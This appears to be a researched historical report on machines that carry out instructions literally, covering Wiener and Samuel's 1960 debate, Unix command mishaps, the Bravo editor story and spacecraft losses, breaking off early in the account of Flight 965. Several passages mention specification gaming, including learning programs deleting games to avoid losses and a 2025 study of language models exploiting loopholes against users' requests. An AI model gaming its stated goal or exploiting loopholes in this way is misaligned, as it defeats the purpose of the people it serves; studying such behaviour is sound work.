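# Machines that took instructions literally: the historical record from command interpreters and expert systems

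## What it means for a machine to follow an instruction literally

Literal execution means carrying out an instruction exactly as it was given, without checking it against what the person wanted. Computers have worked this way for most of their history. A command interpreter is a program that reads a typed command, works out which operation it names and runs it, whether or not it suits the situation. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which gave specialist advice by applying knowledge collected from human experts, were also literal, though less obviously, because they applied their rules only to the facts on record. Both kinds of program could work exactly as designed and still give a result that nobody wanted.

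In this report, an instruction is any expression that tells a person or a machine what to do, such as a spoken sentence, a typed command or a line in a rule book. Some instructions name an action, while others name a result and leave the action open. The result or measure that someone tells the machine to achieve is the stated goal, which may differ from the result the person wants. Nearly all instructions also depend on unstated conditions, which the speaker leaves out because any person would assume them.

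People fill in unstated conditions with common sense, which as a working definition is the everyday knowledge and reasoning that nearly all of them share and rarely state. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, blamed the lack of common sense for the brittleness of expert systems, meaning that they were hard to extend beyond their intended scope and usually gave no sign of having left it. He also admitted that researchers had no agreed account of what common sense is. He split it into knowledge and reasoning, but conceded that the split did not hold, since one programmer can build in as a method of reasoning what another writes down as a fact. His examples are more useful. The lecture's later section *Common Sense Knowledge* lists, among other things, the effects of one's own actions, the behaviour of physical objects, and what other people know, want and dislike. A machine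 is context-blind when it has no representation of the facts about the situation that would show an instruction to be unsuitable.

### One request and three gaps

Suppose an office worker tells an assistant, human or mechanical, "throw out the old papers on my desk". The result can differ from what she wanted in three ways.

She may have said the wrong thing. She meant the papers on the shelf, the word "desk" came out, and the assistant clears the desk. Here the words differ from those she intended. The computing equivalent is a mistyped file name. A colleague who had watched her sort the shelf all morning might stop and ask, whereas a program that receives only the word has no grounds for doubt. (Letting the program guess is not a safe cure either, as the deletion of files by one guessing program would show.)

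Or she said exactly what she meant, but the pile contains a lease that she signed eleven years ago and that is still in force. The lease is an old paper on the desk, so it fits every word of the instruction. The instruction is still wrong for the lease, because it depended on her no longer needing anything in the pile, a condition she never mentioned. An assistant with a record of each paper's age and position, but not its legal standing, will throw the lease out.

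The remaining gap appears when the assistant may choose its own means. Suppose it treats the request as a goal of having no old papers on the desk, and moves the pile onto her chair. This meets the goal but defeats her purpose, which was to have somewhere to work. Researchers use the term specification gaming for satisfying a stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *Loopholes* (Bridgers, Glassman and colleagues, 2021) mentions learning programs that deleted games to avoid the negative score for losing, an example taken from a public list of such cases.

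The worker named the action that destroyed the lease, but the assistant selected the action that buried the chair, which she would never have named, because it scored well against the goal. The two cases are easy to confuse because she will say "that isn't what I wanted" in both. More knowledge of the situation, together with a rule for using it, would have saved the lease but would not by itself have saved the chair. An assistant could have every relevant fact about chairs on record and still rank its options only by the number of papers left on the desk.

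### Why the conditions stay unstated

Even if the worker had said "throw out the old papers on my desk, except the ones I still need", her instruction might still have needed more qualifications. The philosopher John Searle gave reasons to think that there are always more to add, and Recanati (2002) sets them out in *The Limits of Expressibility*. A customer who orders a steak with fried potatoes assumes that the waiter will not deliver it to his house or bring it encased in concrete. Someone who hears "cut the grass" and stabs the lawn with a knife has not done what the speaker asked, although "cut" is the right word and has its ordinary meaning.

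Searle's argument, as Recanati reports it, depends on three properties of these background assumptions. First, there is an indefinite number of them behind any utterance. Second, they affect what counts as compliance. If shops sold strips of turf to customers who wanted a lawn in a hurry, slicing the grass might be what the speaker wanted. Third, nobody can write them into the sentence without relying on further assumptions to interpret the added words. For example, when the office worker refers to papers she still needs, she leaves open what she needs them for and until when. If she adds "for tax or legal purposes", the assistant still has to decide whether a photocopy counts.

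Not everyone accepts this conclusion. The philosopher Jerrold Katz held that anything a speaker means in a given context can be fully expressed by another sentence that does not depend on the context, and that people rely on context mainly to keep their sentences short. Searle had earlier defended the principle that whatever can be meant can be said, and he later denied that his work on background assumptions contradicted it. Recanati finds this denial hard to reconcile with the principle's natural reading. For the history of computing, it is enough that people who write instructions cannot in practice list every condition beforehand. Even if Katz is right, somebody has to find the complete sentence before the machine acts, and on his own account it may be very long.

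Searle's examples also complicate the word "literal". On his view, the man who stabs the lawn has failed to obey the order, so it is wrong to say he obeyed it too strictly. In a 1978 essay quoted in *A contextualist challenge*, Searle argued that for many sentences literal meaning applies only relative to a set of background assumptions. If so, no machine acts on the words alone. In place of a human background, it has a programmer's earlier decision about what each command does. "Exactly as expressed" therefore has to mean "according to the program's fixed definition of the command".

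### Failures that are not literal execution

Many computer failures have nothing to do with following instructions literally. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines failure by reference to a system's function, meaning what people intended it to do, and separates that function from the written specification. A system can therefore fail by departing from its specification or by complying with one that did not adequately describe its function. Literal execution belongs to the second kind. Avižienis and colleagues call the cause a specification fault, and they observe that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, through its consequences, and may disagree about whether it was a failure at all.

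The builder of a command interpreter would say that it worked when it deleted the file the user named, but would call a programming error or a hardware fault a malfunction. A programming error is a departure from what the programmer set out to build, such as an unchecked buffer, where a program accepts more data than it has set aside room for. A hardware fault is a physical event, and it can occur even when the program is faultless, as when cosmic rays disturb the machine.

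Here, "instruction" means what the person using the system told it to do, or a rule that an expert or an official gave the builders to put into it. Mistakes the builders made while writing the code are a separate matter. In a sense, a computer always executes its code literally, bugs included, so treating the code itself as the instruction would make the term cover every program that has ever run, and it would be useless. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, and some cases will need judgment. For example, a programmer who forgets to ask for confirmation before a deletion has arguably made both a programming mistake and a specification mistake.

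Disobedience is different again, because it requires understanding. In an example from Bridgers and colleagues, a father tells his daughter that it is time to put the tablet down. She disobeys if she keeps hold of it and goes on playing, but if she lays it on the table and goes on playing there, she has found a loophole. To an observer this looks much like literal execution, but the reasoning behind it is entirely different. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) lists what using a loophole requires: the agent has to represent its own goals, infer the other party's, see that the two conflict, and notice an ambiguity in the instruction that it can use. A command interpreter does none of these things. Bridgers and colleagues remarked in 2021 that machines of the time no more misunderstood on purpose than a collapsing bridge is lazy. The 2025 paper, however, puts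 language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text) into such conflicts. In one, the model has the goal of keeping as many gold rings as possible, the user has asked for some of them, and the loophole is to hand over one. For these newer systems, experiments are needed to determine whether an over-literal response comes from a failure to understand the instruction or from something more like the daughter's manoeuvre.

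### Work-to-rule

Human organisations depend on unstated conditions too, and a work-to-rule strike exploits this. Employees stay at their posts and follow the written rules so strictly that the work slows or stops. In 1972 the English Court of Appeal examined one such action on the British railways in *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)*. The unions had told employees to ban overtime and rest-day working, and to work to rule. In practice, working to rule meant giving an unreasonably literal reading to some rules, such as a driver's duty to satisfy himself that the engine was in order. Lord Denning, the senior judge, said that the railway ran efficiently and safely when people read the rules reasonably and as they had always applied them, but that an unreasonable reading brought it to a halt.

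Railway employees who worked to rule applied the specific rules in their rule book strictly, but ignored its general rule to make every effort to help the trains run and to prevent avoidable delay. The case therefore doesn't show, as people usually claim, that nobody could run anything by obeying all the rules. It shows what happens when people follow specific rules without regard to their purpose. This arguably makes it a better comparison with machines than the popular version, because a programmer can turn "check the engine" into a list of operations, but it is much less clear what operations "prevent avoidable delay" would require.

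Work-to-rule differs from a machine's literal execution in motive. The railwaymen knew what the rules were for and set out to defeat that purpose, and in Denning's view this aim put them in breach of contract. Lord Justice Buckley reasoned that an employee who keeps to the letter of the agreement but wilfully defeats its commercial purpose breaks an implied term. Work-to-rule is therefore a loophole, like the tablet on the table, and shares only its outcome with literal execution. It is unclear how far the ruling reaches. Thompsons' *Burgess and others v Stevedoring Services Limited [2002] IRLR 810*, a trade union law firm's note on a later case, presents the 1972 position as the law "up until now".

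"Work-to-rule" also covers a milder practice, in which employees do what their contracts require and no more. The Irish Times' *More than 100,000 public sector workers to begin industrial action on Wednesday* (2026) reported an action that included a work-to-rule in 30 hospitals. According to The Southern Star's *Industrial action taken by SNAs and teachers will disrupt schools* (2026), the union Fórsa told special needs assistants to "withdraw goodwill", which ruled out helping with clubs and attending planning meetings, and some schools were set to lose morning supervision. A principal in West Cork said the duties that staff perform outside normal hours are vital to running a school. The schools stood to lose work that the contracts had never mentioned, even though nobody in the dispute was reading a rule perversely.

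### Four grades of evidence

Stories about machines taking instructions literally are easy to find, but the evidence for them varies widely. It helps to sort them into four grades by who established the facts and how.

An official investigation is the best source for what happened in a single case, because investigators can examine records and equipment, question witnesses and test one explanation against another. Avižienis and colleagues expect a board of inquiry or a court to be necessary when a mistake has caused financial loss or deaths and someone must decide whether incompetence was to blame. But an inquiry normally begins because something went wrong, so it doesn't show how often the same system worked well. It also covers only what falls within its remit. The railway judgment is strong evidence of what the unions told their members to do and of the intention behind it. Denning also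 remarked on how well the railway normally ran, but he used this as a premise and the court did not measure it.

Controlled studies can support comparisons because the researcher decides what varies. In a 2021 paper, Bridgers and colleagues gave 55 adults short scenarios in which a child complied with a parent, refused, or found a loophole. The adults expected the loophole to bring less trouble than refusal. Twenty children gave similar answers in what the researchers called a pilot because the sample was small. *Learning Loopholes*, a larger follow-up with 733 participants across four studies, again found that children expect less trouble from a loophole than from non-compliance. These results apply to the people and tasks studied. Participants were judging stories, and children may behave differently at home. The 2021 paper also surveyed 260 parents about their own children, but the survey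 had no experimental controls and, as the researchers note, relied on the parents' memories.

In a critic's test, someone who doubts a working system gives it an input chosen to expose a weakness. McCarthy did this when he told MYCIN, a medical expert system, about a patient with cholera. One such test can refute the claim that a system never produces a certain kind of output, and others can repeat the test if the system still runs. The test cannot give a failure rate, because the critic was looking for a failure. It also cannot show that a competent user would have acted on the output, as McCarthy conceded about his own example.

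The weakest grade of evidence is the retold anecdote. EconLog's *KevinDC on Jakarta Local Knowledge Rules and Marines* repeats an account by the political scientist James C. Scott, supplied by a reader, of Paris taxi drivers who would all begin to obey the traffic code at an agreed moment and so bring the city to a standstill. The passage gives no date and cites no witness. The story may well be true, but the passage can establish only that it circulates and that people find it a good illustration. It cannot support Scott's much larger claim that in any office or factory the work gets done only through informal understandings outside the rules. Such an anecdote is still useful as a lead, since it sometimes points to a log, a report or a participant who can confirm it, but further retellings add no evidence if they all go back to the same source.

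## Early warnings and the first reply, 1959 to 1964

The worry that a machine might do harm by obeying is older than most of the cases that now illustrate it. In December 1959 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a lecture in Chicago on the dangers of automation. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. *Science* printed a version of the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it, he rejected the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in, which people often took to mean that they could step in at any time and change what a machine was doing. His examples of what might go wrong were hypothetical or came from fiction, and the only working machines he described were programs that played board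 games, chiefly checkers. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written such a checkers program, replied in *Science* four months later.

### The bottle factory and the war game

One sentence of the article describes a bottle factory whose owner has it programmed for maximum productivity. The unsaleable stock may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His stated goal is output, and the unstated condition is that somebody will buy the bottles. The factory does only what he asked for. A foreman would have noticed the full warehouse and said something. The factory is more like the assistant who threw out the lease, because its program has either no record of sales or no rule connecting sales with production.

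Wiener thought it likely that armies would use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Such a machine needs experience, but it could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to teach it anything would probably wipe out humanity. Weapons would also change too quickly for old experience to apply. The machine would therefore have to learn from a war game, which needs rules that define victory. If those rules do not match what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything else, including national survival. Here the machine chooses the means, so the example is closer to the papers piled on the chair than to the lease.

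Wiener also observed that many tales of magic assume its agencies are "literal-minded". A sorcerer's apprentice orders a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father uses a talisman to wish for £200, and an official from his son's factory brings him that sum as consolation for the son's death in the machinery. The two requests go wrong in different ways, though Wiener treated the stories alike. The apprentice's order specified an action but not when to stop, which one more clause would have fixed. Because the father asked for a result, he would have had to rule out every unacceptable way of getting £200 to be safe.

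Wiener's examples fit none of the four grades of evidence described earlier, because he did not claim that any of them had happened. They show that a certain kind of failure is conceivable and easy to understand, but they cannot show that it was likely.

### A claim about purpose and a claim about time

Wiener concluded that if people use a machine they cannot efficiently interfere with once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". This conclusion combines two claims that need separate treatment.

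One of Wiener's warnings was that the stated goal may not be the desired one. He attributed this to communication. When two agencies foreign to each other work together, and one has told the other only part of what the work is for, the results will be unsatisfactory. This would be true of a slow machine as well as a fast one.

The other claim is that a machine may finish, or do irreversible harm, before anyone understands what it is doing. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch but not know when to use it. Wiener granted that people might in principle understand everything a machine did, but he argued that this understanding could come long after the machine had completed its task.

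Either problem is usually bearable without the other. If the machine is slow and its work is visible, the owner can correct a badly stated goal after the first few bad results, and if the goal is right, speed is an advantage. The danger Wiener described comes from the combination. The bottle factory illustrates this rather poorly because six months is not fast. An owner who looked at his warehouse or his monthly sales would have had plenty of time to act, so the example depends on an owner who has stopped looking. It supports the comparison with ataxia better than the emphasis on speed, although Wiener named the difference in speed between people and machines as one of the chief causes of danger. Later writers have sometimes kept only the claim about purpose. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) quotes the sentence as an early statement of the problem of aligning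 AI with human values, but replaces the words about speed with an ellipsis.

### What the checkers program could show

Wiener's evidence that machines could surprise their makers came from checkers. Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc*, a short book of 1964, explained how a program of this kind works. It gives every legal move a score, based on features such as command of the board, mobility and the number of pieces, and plays the move with the highest score. Suppose it weights those three features in the proportions 9:4:4. A move that rates 3, 2 and 1 on them scores 39, while a move that rates 2, 3 and 3 scores 42, so the program plays the latter. (The proportions are Wiener's illustration and the ratings are invented.)

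A program with fixed weights plays rigidly, and a trick that beats it once will always beat it. A learning program also keeps a record of past games. From time to time it stops playing and works out which weighting would have fitted the won games best. If the best weighting is 10:3:2, the same two moves now score 38 and 35, and the program reverses its choice. The programmer wrote the procedure for changing the weights, but did not choose the new weights or the moves that follow from them.

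In 1960 Wiener reported that checkers programs could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He was more careful in his book, where he wrote that Samuel's machine beat Samuel fairly consistently for a considerable period, but that Samuel said he was no checkers expert to begin with, and that after some further instruction Samuel could win again.

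This is good evidence that a program can produce moves its author did not foresee, but it does not support the claim about purpose, because the rules of checkers define winning completely. Wiener himself pointed out that there may be great doubt about how to win such a game but none about whether someone has won it. Samuel therefore stated the goal he wanted, and every surprising move served it. The nearest thing to a literal-minded error was a weakness in the end game. Most programs of the time were clumsy at finishing off an opponent because they used the same strategy throughout, although with few pieces left the main task is to move into position rather than attack directly. This is a real example of a rule applied beyond the situation it suited, though the worst possible result was a lost game.

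### Samuel's reply

In his reply, extracted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel argued that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. Except in the infrequent case of a malfunction, he wrote, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions a machine appears to have are either the programmer's, specified in advance, or subsidiary ones derived from those by rules the programmer also specified. It cannot act until someone has told it how to proceed. Samuel argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as machines.

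This reply applies to part of Wiener's article. He had compared machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both intelligent and subservient but cannot fully have both. He also wrote that the machine takeover predicted by the nineteenth-century writer Samuel Butler was coming nearer as machines improved. That machines have no will of their own is a relevant objection to the fear that they will stop obeying.

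But the bottle factory ruins its owner without having a will. It carries out an intention that he specified in advance, which is how Samuel says machines behave. If Samuel's premises are true, a machine will carry out a badly stated goal as faithfully as a good one. His exception for malfunctions does not apply, because nothing in the factory has broken down and the fault is in the goal the owner gave it.

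The phrase "nothing comes out which has not been put in" can also mean either that every output follows from the program and its data, or that somebody foresaw the output. Only the second meaning would be reassuring, and Samuel's own program is a counterexample to it. Wiener made this point in 1964. He accepted that the designer had in one sense built in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence, but denied that the designer had foreseen all of its new habits, because otherwise he would have had no trouble beating it. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" leave room for the same problem. In the war game, the machine could derive the subsidiary intention of sacrificing the country, strictly by rule, from the instruction to win on points. Samuel could trace that sacrifice back to the programmer's instructions, but the programmer would never have intended it.

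The reply does establish where responsibility lies, and Samuel held to this for the rest of his career. In March 1981 he drafted comments on an earlier, more optimistic paper by Wiener. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later fears as "largely unjustified" and his concern with the dangers of automation as an "almost paranoid obsession". In another draft, kept in the same file as his covering letter, Samuel (1981) complained of people who blame the computer for human failings. Yet in that file he also endorsed Wiener's 1952 view that machines are dangerous because they embody our own stupidities and shortcomings, not because they have an independent will. He called this conclusion "still valid", and it also fits the bottle factory.

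So the two men disagreed less about literal machines than the tone of their exchange suggests. Wiener's concern with such machines was also long-standing. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, an unpublished article he drafted for *The New York Times* in 1949 already cited the monkey's paw and predicted that machines would do what people ask and not what they ought to ask.

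Public discussion concentrated on the fear that machines would take over. Freethink reproduces a 1960 newspaper headline in which IBM experts give assurances that electronic brains will not take over man's world, and Samuel's *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Burck's *Fortune* feature *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) opened with the old fear that man-made devices might destroy their makers, and listed the sorcerer's apprentice together with Frankenstein's monster. Samuel's argument is a good answer to the story of the monster, which turns on its maker, but not to that of the apprentice's broom, which does as it is told.

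### Lovelace's older version

Samuel's view was more than a century old. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical calculator designed by Charles Babbage. Punched cards, like those used in Jacquard looms, were to control its operations. In the best-known passage, which Libarynth's *the analytical engine* transcribes, Lovelace wrote that the engine has no pretensions to "originate anything" and can do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

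This is Samuel's premise, but Lovelace did not use it to claim that the engine was safe from error. Lovelace, in *Notes by the Translator*, considered the objection that somebody must first work out the operations, and that mistakes could enter there. She agreed. Even if the mechanism never errs, she wrote, "the cards may give it wrong orders". Her defence was that the risk is smaller than when people have to calculate the numbers themselves, and that one set of cards serves for every case of a formula. (The same generality would presumably spread a mistake in the cards to every case as well.)

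The resemblance to Wiener is limited. Lovelace had in mind errors in the mathematical analysis, which are closer to programming mistakes than to a goal that someone stated correctly and then regretted. But she had already seen that a machine that follows orders is only as reliable as those orders. She also thought the engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between pitched sounds in a form it could operate on, so she evidently did not take "originates nothing" to mean that its output would be simple or familiar.

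### What Wiener added in 1964

Wiener had applied the word "literal-minded" only to magic in the *Science* article, but in *God and Golem, Inc.* he extended it to machines, particularly those that learn. Wiener wrote that a machine set to play for victory will produce victory, if anything, without regard to any other consideration. In his example, a machine trained on war games will pursue victory even if it means exterminating its own side, unless the programmer has included survival in the definition of victory.

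That repairs one omission, but if Searle was right that the background conditions are endless, the programmer would still have to say who must survive and in what state. Wiener saw at least the practical side of this difficulty. He wrote that people normally look a short way ahead and deal with new problems as they come up, but that the designer of a goal-seeking machine must foresee every step. He did not think failsafe devices were enough. An engineer who knows that a pump may break down can design it to empty itself instead of exploding, but cannot do this for a danger that nobody has recognised.

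The book also improved on the claim about time. Wiener argued that a person who wants something can usually compare progress with expectations along the way and turn back. He thought catastrophe much more likely when the machine does its own checking and nobody can inspect it until it has finished. He said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could use to take over if it headed for a tree. In this account, the danger depends on whether anyone can see what is happening and step in, which fits the slow bottle factory better than the emphasis on speed did.

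Wiener's evidence had not improved as much. On nuclear weapons, he wrote that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States and Russia were toying with learning machines to decide when to launch, but this was only a suspicion. He was more concrete about what to do when nobody can reduce success to a formal rule. Machine translation already existed, but he did not trust it with anything important, so he proposed that an expert linguist teach the machine and choose among its candidate translations. He thought the same applied at least as strongly to medical diagnosis, where machines might pick out useful signs for a doctor but did not need to complete the diagnosis themselves. He predicted that a medical machine with a "closed, permanent policy" would sooner or later cause much ill health and many deaths, though such machines then featured mainly in plans for future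 medicine.

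## Command interpreters, from the terminal to the cockpit, 1960s to 1995

While Norbert Wiener and Samuel argued about learning machines, people at computer terminals were getting used to a much simpler kind. The time-sharing systems of the 1960s let several people use one computer at once, and a command interpreter processed each line they typed. The interpreter is the plainest example of literal execution because it chooses neither goals nor means. It therefore cannot go wrong in the way that Wiener's war game does.

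### From a typed line to forty deleted files

Unix, an operating system that Bell Telephone Laboratories developed from the end of the 1960s, has a command interpreter called the shell. Suppose a programmer is working in a directory of 40 files. Twelve have names ending in `.o`, which marks intermediate files that a compiler can easily produce again. The other 28 include the source code she wrote herself. She means to delete the twelve by typing `rm *.o`, where `rm` is the command that removes files, but she accidentally adds a space and types `rm * .o`.

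The shell first splits the line at the spaces. She meant to type two words, `rm` and `*.o`, but she typed three: `rm`, `*` and `.o`.

The shell then expands the wildcards, characters that stand for other characters. An asterisk matches any run of characters, so the shell would have replaced `*.o` with the names of the twelve files. An asterisk alone matches every name in the directory except those that begin with a dot (hidden files), so the shell replaces it with all 40 names. The word `.o` contains no wildcard, so the shell leaves it unchanged.

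The shell takes the first word, `rm`, as the name of a program, searches a short list of directories for it, then starts it and passes it the remaining words. The program runs with the permissions of the person who typed the line, so it can delete files in that directory if she can.

| Step | `rm *.o` (intended) | `rm * .o` (typed) |
|---|---|---|
| Words after splitting | 2 | 3 |
| Names passed to `rm` | 12 | 41 |
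| Files deleted | 12 | 40 |
| Message on the screen | none | cannot find `.o` |

The program works through its 41 names, deletes the first 40 and reports that it cannot find a file called `.o`. This is the only error message, and it appears after the 40 files are gone. Unless the programmer has a backup, she has lost 28 files that she wanted to keep.

Nothing in this sequence represents her reason for typing the line. The interpreter splits the line at spaces, expands patterns by matching spelling, and finds the program by name. The permission check comes closest to testing whether the deletion should happen, but it tests only whether she is allowed to delete these files, which she is because she owns them.

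The division of labour between the two programs makes a check harder to add. The shell handles the asterisk but has no information about what `rm` does. `rm` does the deleting, but by then the shell has replaced the asterisk, so `rm` cannot distinguish a user who typed one character from one who typed forty names. A colleague looking over her shoulder would probably notice that something was wrong, since nobody who asks for everything needs to add `.o`. That requires both the original line and the information that the command deletes things, and neither program has both. The advantage of this division is that every program gets wildcards without its author writing any code for them.

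This is the first of the three gaps described at the start, in which the words differ from those the person intended. The person made the mistake, and the interpreter executed the command literally. But the design determined how much was lost, because a single space could turn a routine command into a disastrous one and nothing could undo the result.

### Norman's complaint and the replies

In *The Truth about Unix*, a draft that circulated over a computer network in August 1981, the psychologist Donald Norman (1981) listed his own mishaps after 20 years as a heavy user of computers. One was removing every file in a directory by typing an extra space, as in `rm paper *` instead of `rm paper*`. He then altered his copy of `rm` so that it moved files into a directory named "deleted" and removed them only when he logged off. The altered program had no more information about his purpose than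 the original, but it gave Norman, the one person who knew that purpose, some time to notice the mistake.

Most of Norman's article is about other faults, such as inconsistent command names and programs that give no sign of what they are doing, but two of his examples show a system carrying out a command literally when the user had made no typing error. In one, a user wants to join several files whose names start with "paper" into a new file, and types `cat paper* > paper.all`. The new file's name also starts with "paper", so by Norman's account the shell included it among the files to be joined, and the system went on copying the file into itself. The user typed the command she intended, but she left out a condition that any clerk would have assumed, that the new file should not be one of the files being joined.

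The other example is the standard text editor, `ed`. A user who typed `q` after an hour's work lost that work, because `q` meant quit and saving was a separate command. Norman sarcastically gave the designers' side, that if you had wanted to save your work, you would have said so. Other programmers had already written editors that warned users before discarding unsaved work.

A warning or a question does not always help, though. Norman described `dsw`, a program that went through a directory and asked for a yes or no about each file, with "yes" meaning delete. A user who saw the name of an important file and thought "yes, I'd better keep that one" was answering a different question, and destroyed the file. Dennis Ritchie, one of the designers of Unix, explained the program's origin a few days later in messages collected as dmr and jerry (1981), *On the etymology of dsw* ("dmr" was his login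 name). The name stood for "delete from switches", because the original version took its input from the computer's console switches. According to Ritchie's mock manual page, somebody wrote it in two minutes to delete one particular file.

In the same exchange Jerry Wall, who administered Unix at the University of Illinois, gave reasons for the system's silence. Its first users worked at Teletypes, which printed at 110 or 150 baud. At the slower speed, roughly ten characters a second, a warning of 60 characters would have taken six seconds of noisy printing. There was also no project manager to make the commands consistent, and for years programmers had no convenient way to write an error message. (Ritchie advised readers to take Wall's history with a dose of salt.)

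Wall also reported that `rm *` had long worried the staff at Illinois, but a proposal to make the command ask permission before deleting many files met "large scale user opposition". The system programmer compromised by letting each user choose whether to have the protection. This is only one administrator's recollection of one department, but it suggests that literal execution was partly something users wanted. People who delete files deliberately every day would have to answer the prompt each time, though it would help them only on the rare occasion when they made a mistake.

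Norman's critics made better and worse arguments than this one. A Berkeley programmer objected that he had compared an old version of Unix with a newer one and credited Berkeley with improvements that Bell Laboratories had made. Another contributor replied that old age is not for sissies, and "Neither is UNIX", but a third pointed out that this does not answer the criticism.

In the most substantial reply, *Misunderstanding about Unix*, Bill Nowicki (1981) argued that Norman had confused levels. He said the designers had made the basic commands simple and powerful so that other people could build friendlier ones on top. Two Stanford students had already done so, with an interpreter that could restore deleted files. Nowicki concluded that Norman should have criticised how people used Unix, not Unix itself.

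Nowicki was right that Unix made the repair easy. Norman agreed, and doubted that any other system would have let him replace `rm` so readily. But the argument shifts responsibility for the problem without solving it. A secretary who uses the basic commands gets their behaviour, whatever somebody could have built on top of them. Nowicki granted that users everywhere were reinventing the same improvements. *Datamation*, a trade magazine, printed Norman's article that November with a rebuttal by Mike Lesk, as gwyn (1981) told the same mailing list in *Important article about UNIX*.

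Neither side knew how often such accidents happened. Norman wrote that his laboratory's secretaries kept using Unix only because he and his colleagues insisted, while Wall wrote that the secretaries in his department had repeatedly asked for a Unix system of their own. A better estimate requires records of what people type. *Interface Design and Multivariate Analysis of UNIX Command Use* (Hanson, Kraut and Farber, 1984) applied statistical methods to command use. Even so, an error rate from command records is not a rate of harmful literal execution. Most mistyped commands are harmless, because the shell finds no program of that name and does nothing. The harmful ones are valid commands. A mistaken `rm *` runs without an error message and looks the same in the records as a deliberate one. The mistyped `rm * .o` would count as one error, for the missing file `.o`.

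### The story of "edit"

`ed` also treated typed letters as either commands or text for the document, depending on its mode, and it didn't show which mode was active. Norman's users kept typing commands into their documents by accident.

A well-known story about Bravo, an editor that Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto created in 1974 for its Alto computer, describes the opposite mistake. A user types "edit" while the program is treating letters as commands. The "e" selects everything in the document, the "d" deletes the selection, the "i" begins an insertion, and the "t" becomes the document's only text.

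This story is poorly documented. *Bravo and Gypsy* (2009), a blog post, quotes it from *Dealers of Lightning*, Michael Hiltzik's history of the research centre, which calls it a "standard cautionary joke". Another post, *The Gypsy document editor*, quotes a textbook by Brad Myers that calls it a "classic story". The versions differ on what the user was doing. In Hiltzik's, she is inattentive and in the wrong mode, while in Myers's she thinks she is outside the editor, where typing "edit" would start it. Neither passage identifies a user, a date or a lost document, and Hiltzik, who calls the story a joke, hardly claims that the accident happened.

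There is better evidence that the commands worked this way than that the incident happened. In a passage from its Bravo manual, quoted by the software company Tiny, Xerox (1979) explained that D deleted the selected text and U brought it back. Retellings tend to leave out the undo command, which might have let the user in the story recover her document if it could reach back past the insertion to the deletion before it.

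If somebody did lose a document this way, the fault lay mainly in the interface. She was mistaken about which mode the program was in, but she made no typing error, and each letter did what the manual specified for that mode. Larry Tesler and his collaborator Mott, two of Bravo's critics inside Xerox, also blamed the interface. According to *pc moments 047*, they thought Bravo was the best editor available but disliked its modes.

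### Two lost spacecraft

The best-known early example of a typed command moving machinery is the loss of Mariner 1, an American probe bound for Venus, though it is probably not a case of literal execution. On 22 July 1962 a safety officer destroyed the rocket carrying the probe less than five minutes after launch because it had gone off course. Accounts agree that the guidance program lacked one symbol but differ on which one. NASA's catalogue of missions lists it as a hyphen, and Arthur C. Clarke called it the most expensive hyphen in history. The historian Paul Ceruzzi, in a 1989 book on computers in aerospace, describes it as a bar over a letter in the handwritten guidance equations. The bar meant that the program should use smoothed values. Without it, the program treated small fluctuations in speed as real and tried to correct them. A third version, in which a programmer typed a full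 stop instead of a comma, seems to come from a different NASA project.

Whichever symbol it was, the mistake was in the code or in the equations behind it. By the distinction drawn earlier, this was a programming error or a specification fault, not an instruction that the rocket followed too strictly. A hardware fault also contributed. According to NASA's account, the rocket's radio beacon failed several times during the flight, and the missing symbol mattered because the program then had to deal with bad data.

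The Soviet probe Phobos 1 left for Mars in July 1988. At the end of August, controllers sent it a faulty set of commands that switched off the thrusters it used to control its orientation. The spacecraft drifted, its solar panels turned away from the Sun, and its batteries ran down. On 2 September it did not respond to controllers. In the usual account, an operator left out a single character, the altered sequence happened to trigger a routine meant for ground tests, and the computer that should have checked the commands was out of service.

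If that is right, the spacecraft was lost in the same way as files deleted by `rm * .o`. A slip turned one valid instruction into another, and the receiving machine carried it out. Nobody would want the thrusters off during the flight, but that condition was left unstated, although a programmer could have written it as a rule in a line or two. Someone also sent the commands without the normal check. The spacecraft was worse off than the directory of files because, by the time the controllers missed its signal, the command had left it without enough power to receive a correction.

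### Flight 965

The crash near Cali, Colombia, is far better documented. American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757, left Miami nearly two hours late on 20 December 1995 and hit a mountain that evening, killing 159 of the 163 people aboard. The *Cali Accident Report* (1996), by the country's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, reconstructs the flight from the voice and data recorders and the navigation computer's memory, which investigators recovered from the wreckage.

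That computer, part of the flight management system, stored the positions of radio beacons around the world and could steer the aircraft to any of them. To change course, a pilot typed a beacon's identifier, looked at the proposed route on a map display and pressed a key marked "execute".

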